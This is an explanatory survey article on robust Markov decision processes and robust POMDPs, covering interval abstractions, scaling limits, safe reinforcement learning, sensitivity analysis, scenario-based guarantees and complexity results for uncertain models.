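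In the experiment, the drone had 12 steps to reach a position of at least 8 while keeping its speed below 10. The model had 480 regions, and the calculation took about three seconds. The researchers kept the noise close to zero to isolate the effect of the mass, and compared their controller with one that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. They called a controller safe from a given starting state if its success rate in simulation was at least the rate calculated from its model. Theirs was safe from every starting state, even for masses well outside the range. At the edge of the range, the other controller was unsafe from only 6% of starting states, but the simpler model cannot be used to identify which ones.

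### The dimension limit

The same paper shows that the method can run out of memory on small problems. Its second experiment models a building with five heated rooms, where the power of each radiator is uncertain by 10%. The state has ten dimensions: the temperatures of the five rooms and their five radiators. Even a two-room version, with four dimensions, caused a memory error on the coarsest grid.

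The researchers avoided the problem by planning for each room separately and treating heat from the neighbouring rooms as a bounded disturbance. Each room must stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, so neighbouring rooms can differ by at most 5 °C. Each room's model then needs only two dimensions, and the largest model took eight minutes to solve. The solution is cautious because it allows for the worst possible disturbance at every step. It also works only if the other rooms stay within their limits, and only for systems that can be divided in this way.

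The article's fourth challenge is high-dimensional models. A grid with $\kappa$ cells along each of $n$ axes has $\kappa^n$ regions, and an interval MDP may need two bounds for every action and every pair of regions. In 2023, Badings and colleagues wrote that models with more than about six dimensions remained challenging, as did tasks that need a fine grid. They suggested first finding a candidate policy with a fast path planner, then building the abstraction only for the regions the policy is likely to visit.

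Much of the later progress has come from better ways of storing the bounds. If the noise on each coordinate is independent, the probability of landing in a region is the product of one probability per axis, so intervals can be stored for each axis instead of each region. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, developed this idea for systems with known dynamics and proved that it never makes the uncertainty set larger and can make it smaller. Suppose a drone drifts left rather than right with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and forward rather than backward with a probability in the same range. Multiplying the bounds allows each of the four combinations a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. The uncertainty set then includes a distribution with probability 0.34 each for left-forward and right-backward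 and 0.16 each for the other two. Storing separate intervals for each axis excludes this distribution, because it makes the two drifts correlated even though the noise is independent.

In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues extended the approach to systems with unknown dynamics. Their method needs only observed transitions and a limit on how fast the dynamics can vary from point to point. It uses this limit to draw a box around each observation, then counts boxes one axis at a time and calculates Clopper–Pearson bounds from the counts. The table compares it with a 2025 method that stores a separate interval for each pair of regions. The percentages are guaranteed chances of completing the task, with 95% confidence, from 25,000 samples for each state and action.

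| System | Dimensions | Regions | Memory, separate intervals | Memory, per axis | Guarantee, separate intervals | Guarantee, per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 0.16 GB | 0.04 GB | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 80 GB | 3.4 GB | out of memory | 86.8% |

The benefit is larger when data are scarce. With 1,000 samples for each state and action, the unicycle's guarantee rises from 0.1% to 26.8%.

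According to Nazeri and colleagues, methods that learn the abstraction from data could not previously handle four dimensions. So in November 2026, methods for unknown systems still fell short of the six dimensions that the article gave as a rough limit for abstractions in general. The amount of data needed is also a problem. The planar robot has nine actions, so 25,000 samples for each state and action add up to about 180 billion transitions, which a simulator can produce but a physical robot can't.

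Learning from data also conflicts with the assumption of a known graph. A finite data set can't rule out any transition, so every upper bound in the learned model is positive. In a task such as staying in a safe area forever, nature can then assign a small probability to leaving at each step, which makes the worst-case probability of success 0 under any controller. Tasks with a deadline don't have this problem.

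In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) make the sets tighter for a given grid. A box that straddles two regions adds nothing to the lower bound of either, so an interval MDP may allow nature to avoid both, which the real system cannot do. Gracia and Lahijanian assign the box's probability to the pair of regions and let nature choose only between them. They prove that the resulting guarantees are at least as tight as those from interval MDPs on the same grid, and their algorithm for computing the worst case is fast.

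Wang, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees*, store a separate uncertainty set for each robot in a team whose members move independently and share only a task. In a test with four robots, their method needed about 200 times less memory than an interval MDP, even though it used a grid with about a million times more cells.

These methods can handle many more dimensions when a system has independent parts. Without such structure, the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten cells per axis give a million regions in six dimensions and ten billion in ten. Even the per-axis method of Mathiesen and colleagues takes time exponential in the number of dimensions.

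### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, usually without a model. Badings and colleagues discuss several ways to make this safer. One is to change the objective, for example to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Suppose a policy earns 10 in 90% of runs and loses 20 in the rest. Its average return is 7, but its CVaR at level 0.2 is −5. A policy that always earns 5 has a lower average return but a much higher CVaR. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and values near 0 approach the worst case. CVaR guards against bad outcomes under given probabilities, though, so an agent that has the probabilities wrong also needs a robust MDP or something similar.

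A Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the agent's belief about the unknown probabilities to the state. The value of an action then includes the value of what the agent would learn from it, so the optimal policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. Solving the model exactly is infeasible for realistic problems because the belief must cover every unknown parameter.

Sometimes the agent has only a fixed data set, such as hospital records, and can't try out actions itself. It may overrate an action that appears only a few times in the data and happened to go well. Safe policy improvement aims for a new policy that, with high probability, does better than the one that produced the data. Some methods copy the old policy where data are scarce, and others penalise rarely visited states.

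A shield is a separate program that blocks any action that risks violating a safety rule and lets the agent choose among the rest as it learns. Badings and colleagues cite work in which shields also made learning faster. But identifying risky actions requires a model, and if that model contains estimated probabilities, they need error margins too.

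## The six challenges and what later work has done with them

Badings and colleagues close with six challenges for the field:

1. Mixing different types of uncertainty, such as ranges of probabilities and lists of possible models, while keeping the problem tractable.
2. Sensitivity analysis, to find out which gaps in knowledge matter most.
3. Using prior knowledge to make plans less cautious without giving up rigorous guarantees.
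4. Scaling to high-dimensional states and actions.
5. Adapting when the probabilities change.
6. Doing all of this when the agent cannot see the full state.

The previous section covered two challenges, high dimension and changing probabilities. Progress on high dimension has been mainly for systems with independent parts, and the fastest methods for changing probabilities still lack a guarantee. Later work on the other four challenges is mostly theoretical, and includes both new tools for planners and proofs that no general algorithm can exist.

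### A list of possible models

Intervals can't express every kind of ignorance. Suppose a delivery robot knows that one of two corridors is blocked, but not which one. Each possibility is an ordinary MDP, but the two have different graphs, so a robust MDP with a known graph can't contain both. They can be represented together as a multiple-environment MDP, which is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition functions. One of them is the real environment, and the agent needs a policy that works in all of them.

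Multiple-environment MDPs are more general than MDPs but less general than POMDPs. Each one is equivalent to a POMDP in which the only hidden information is which environment is real. The real environment never changes, which makes some questions easier. One is whether a single policy can achieve a temporal-logic goal, such as returning to the charger infinitely often, with probability 1. No algorithm can answer this for every POMDP and every such goal, but Badings and colleagues note that one exists for multiple-environment MDPs.

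*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) shows that the question is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can answer it with a polynomial amount of memory, but probably not in polynomial time. This holds even when the objective is only to reach a target or avoid a bad state. The weaker requirement that the policy has some chance of success in every environment is no harder to check than for ordinary MDPs. The agent can guess an environment at random and follow a policy that might work there, since every guess has some chance of being right.

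*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee et al., 2025) gives a simpler algorithm for success with probability 1. If the robot finds the first corridor open, it can rule out the environment in which that corridor is blocked. The remaining problem has fewer environments, and with only one left it is an ordinary MDP, so the algorithm solves these smaller problems recursively.

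Statistical evidence may make an environment unlikely without ruling it out. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The robot can toss it any number of times, but must then go through one of two doors, and the right door depends on the environment. A few hundred tosses reduce the chance of a wrong choice to less than one in a thousand. More tosses reduce it further, but never to zero. Success is therefore "limit-sure", meaning that its probability can be made arbitrarily close to 1, but not "almost-sure", which requires a probability of exactly 1.

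### Dependent unknowns

Part of the first challenge is also to develop planners that work without the rectangularity assumption, which treats the unknowns at different states and actions as independent. Grand-Clément reviews several families of non-rectangular sets that planners can still handle.

In the first family, called r-rectangular, all the transition probabilities are mixtures of the same $r$ unknown distributions, or factors:

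$$P(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i.$$

The planner knows the weights $u_{sa}(i)$ but knows only that each factor $w^i$ lies in some set. For example, a factory that buys all its replacement machines from one supplier may not know how likely a new machine is to be faulty, but that probability is the same whatever the condition of the machine it replaces.

The papers that introduced these sets claimed that the sets were tractable. Grand-Clément shows that this relies on the extra assumption that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Nature then makes every factor favour the next states with the lowest values. These are the same whatever state the agent is in, so one choice of factors is the worst in every state.

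Without the extra assumption, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard with a single factor. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The agent may also need memory. In a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, the best memoryless policy guarantees a return of −3.33, while a policy whose later choices depend on an early transition guarantees −2.66.

However, the tractable version doesn't make plans any less cautious. Its worst-case value is the same as if every state and action had its own independent uncertainty set, because the shared factors don't effectively restrict nature. Badings and colleagues wanted to drop rectangularity because it makes solutions too conservative, so this family does little to address their challenge.

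Limiting how often the probabilities can depart from their estimates helps more. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most $k$ departures in a run. Suppose a mission has ten steps, each with an estimated 1% chance of failure that can rise to 10%. If it can rise at every step, the guaranteed chance of success is 35%. If it can rise at only two steps, the guarantee is 75%. Planning with this limit requires adding a counter to the state, which makes the model $k+1$ times as large.

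The k-rectangular model extends this idea to other dependencies in problems with a fixed number of steps. Whatever nature has done so far, its remaining options must form one of at most $k$ sets, and the planner tracks which set applies.

Both models make the strong assumption that the agent can see which *probabilities* nature chose. A driver sees whether the car stopped, but not whether its chance of stopping was 0.90 or 0.97. The assumption is reasonable when a departure has a visible cause, such as a storm, but not when the unknown is something like the car's mass.

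### Which transition to sample next

Sensitivity analysis matters when data are expensive. If engineers can afford one more observation, they want to know where it would most improve the worst-case guarantee. Suppose the guarantee is $V$, and a transition with lower bound $\ell_i$ has $N_i$ observations and a half-width of $\varepsilon_i$. With Hoeffding intervals, one more observation shrinks the half-width by about $\varepsilon_i/(2N_i)$. If the estimate itself stays the same, the guarantee rises by roughly

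$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \ell_i} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon_i}{2N_i}.$$

Suppose a message must cross two radio links. The first has an estimated success rate of 0.9 from 100 observations, and the second 0.6 from 400. With 95% intervals, the lower bounds are about 0.76 and 0.53, so the guaranteed chance of delivery is their product, about 0.41. The guarantee is more sensitive to the second link's bound, because its derivative with respect to each bound is the other bound. But another observation of the first link is more than five times as useful for raising the guarantee, because the first link's interval is wider and shrinks faster.

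In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute the derivatives efficiently for larger models by differentiating a linear program around its solution. They can also find the $k$ parameters with the largest derivatives without computing every derivative. Their experiments include models with more than a million states and thousands of parameters, and they use the results to guide data collection.

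A Markov chain has no actions to choose, so this method analyses a policy that is already fixed. Finding a better policy is harder. In the earlier interval example, a safe action was worth 6.5 and a risky one was worth 6 in the worst case. The planner takes the safe action, so slightly narrowing the risky action's interval doesn't change the guarantee, and the derivative is zero. But enough data about the risky action might show that it is better. An agent that samples only where the derivative is large would never find out, which is a good reason to explore with an optimistic policy instead.

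Badings and colleagues also ask the reverse question of how uncertain a model can be before it violates a requirement. If the two links must deliver at least half of all messages, each success rate can be about 0.027 below its estimate. A Hoeffding interval that narrow requires about 2,500 observations per link, so the engineers know how much data they need before collecting it.

### A guarantee for 99% of models

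Prior knowledge often takes the form of a probability distribution over models. How a planner can use it depends on how often the environment draws from that distribution. If it draws new transition probabilities at every step, Grand-Clément shows that only their average matters, so the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. If it draws them once and keeps them, as when they depend on a car's mass, finding the policy with the best average return is intractable in general, even with two possible models.

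Badings and colleagues suggest a policy that works for, say, 99% of the distribution, as a compromise between averaging and guarding against everything. The planner must then decide which 1% to ignore. For a truck of unknown weight, this might be the heaviest 1%. The choice is harder with many unknowns, because the worst models depend on the policy, and the best policy depends on which models the planner ignores. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to discard 10 models from a sample of 1,000.

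Checking a policy that is already fixed is much easier. The method is a simple case of the scenario approach, which replaces a whole distribution with random samples from it. The engineer draws $N$ models, computes the policy's value in each and records the lowest. Could more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution still be worse than that? Only if all $N$ samples happened to miss the worst part, which has a probability of at most

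$$(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this falls below 5% at 299 samples. The engineer can then say, with 95% confidence, that in 99% of models the policy does at least as well as the lowest recorded value. The required number of samples doesn't depend on how many states or unknown parameters the model has. With 1,000 samples, the engineer can discard the four lowest values and still make the same statement about the fifth-lowest.

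The calculation is valid only if the policy was chosen without using the samples. A planner that tuned its policy on the same 299 models would need new samples, or a version of the theorem that accounts for the choice. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the prior is.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) relaxes the need for a known prior. It assumes that environments come from an unknown distribution and that the agent can collect data in a sample of them. The method learns an interval MDP for each sampled environment and uses the worst-case values in the scenario argument. This gives a single guarantee for unseen environments that accounts for both the limited number of sampled environments and the limited data from each. It comes close to meeting the third challenge, provided that the sampled environments are representative and the user can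 accept failure in a small share of new ones.

### Robust POMDPs

In 2023, Badings and colleagues knew of no complexity results for robust POMDPs, except that they are at least as hard as ordinary POMDPs. Researchers also hadn't settled what the model meant. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024), Bovy, Suilen and colleagues found that existing algorithms relied on different assumptions about nature, often unstated, which could change the answer.

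They use the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with some unknown but fixed probability, so this uncertainty is static. Changing wind also pushes it off course, and that uncertainty is dynamic. Some cases are in between. For example, a city might try out different positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones and then leave them in place, so the chance of detection can vary at first but eventually becomes fixed.

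Static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst-case value in an $(s,a)$-rectangular robust MDP, but the values can differ in a robust POMDP. Bovy and colleagues prove this with a small example in which the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ under static uncertainty and 65½ under dynamic. Under partial observability the agent generally needs memory, and nature can lower the agent's reward by using earlier observations to vary its choices.

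The gap in this example is under 2%, but the theorem gives no upper bound on it. A planner that treats the fixed drift from a dented blade as if it could change like wind still gets a valid guarantee, since dynamic uncertainty only gives nature more options. The opposite mistake is dangerous, because a guarantee that assumes a fixed drift may fail in changing wind.

Bovy and colleagues make these assumptions explicit by translating the robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game. The agent and nature take turns, and the game's state records which of nature's choices have become fixed. They prove that the agent always has an optimal policy when the number of steps is fixed, but leave the question open for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

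### The equivalence with games

In August 2026, Latha, Reji and colleagues proved in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the two problems are equivalent. Each can be efficiently translated into the other, so an algorithm for one also solves the other. These complexity results cover ω-regular objectives, a broad class of temporal-logic goals that includes reaching a target and avoiding bad states.

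They turn a robust POMDP into a game by splitting each step into two moves. The agent picks an action, and then nature picks a corner of the uncertainty set. In the earlier interval example, the corners are the distributions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2). If nature picks each corner with equal probability, the resulting distribution is (0.7, 0.3), and other probabilities give every other distribution in the set.

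The reverse translation is harder because nature can have its own states in a game, where it receives an observation before moving. Latha and colleagues replace each of these states with one in which the agent has a single dummy action. The distributions that nature could choose in the game become the corners of that action's uncertainty set.

The proof assumes $(s,a)$-rectangular sets with finitely many corners. It also assumes dynamic uncertainty, so it covers the wind but not the dented blade. It measures a model's size by its full list of corners, which can be very long. An action with 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.02 and 0.08, has only 40 bounds but 184,756 corners.

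The table gives some of the results. In the middle column only the agent has a limited view, while in the last column nature does too. EXPTIME-complete problems can be solved, but they take exponential time in the worst case.

| Question | Robust MDP | Robust POMDP, nature sees the state | Robust POMDP, nature also has a limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent avoid bad states with probability 1? | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
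| Can it reach a target with probability 1? | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | open |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1 of reaching a target? | linear time | undecidable | undecidable |
| Can it guarantee a given probability of reaching a target? | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

The problem in the last row is undecidable even without robustness, because finding the best policy is already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs. The first row is probably the most useful for safety-critical systems, since it shows that an algorithm can always decide whether the agent can stay safe.

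With full observability, the equivalence also makes solving robust MDPs for simple reachability as hard as solving ordinary stochastic games. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for those games, yet the article claims that this reachability problem can be solved in polynomial time. The caveat about zero probabilities from the discounted case applies here too.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, October 2026) extended the equivalence to rewards. Its translations preserve the whole probability distribution of the total reward, up to a constant factor, so the equivalence holds for CVaR and other measures of risk as well as for the average. The constant factor arises because one step of the robust POMDP becomes two moves in the game. For example, a discount factor of 0.81 per step becomes 0.9 per move, and every total reward is multiplied by 0.9.

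For a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can decide whether the agent can guarantee a given expected reward, although the problem is PSPACE-hard. Over an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable when rewards are undiscounted. When they are discounted, no algorithm can always tell whether the best guaranteed value is strictly above a threshold, but Latha and colleagues show that algorithms can approximate that value to any precision.

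### Uncertain games

The most general model in the article's diagram is a partially observable stochastic game whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. As of late 2026, there still seems to be no dedicated work on it.

The equivalence suggests that part of this model isn't new. If the opponent and nature both play against the agent and have the same information, they can act as a single player, and the model is then an ordinary partially observable stochastic game. If they have different information, they are a team whose members can't share what they know. The equivalence doesn't cover that case, or games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed, such as cars merging into the same lane.

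The closest work concerns games without hidden states. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) adds uncertainty sets to games where players move simultaneously. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a basic open question about two-player games with opposed interests. If estimated probabilities converge to the true ones, and no impossible transition becomes possible, the value of the game converges too. But researchers don't know whether a player can always choose one strategy that remains nearly optimal for all sufficiently close probabilities.
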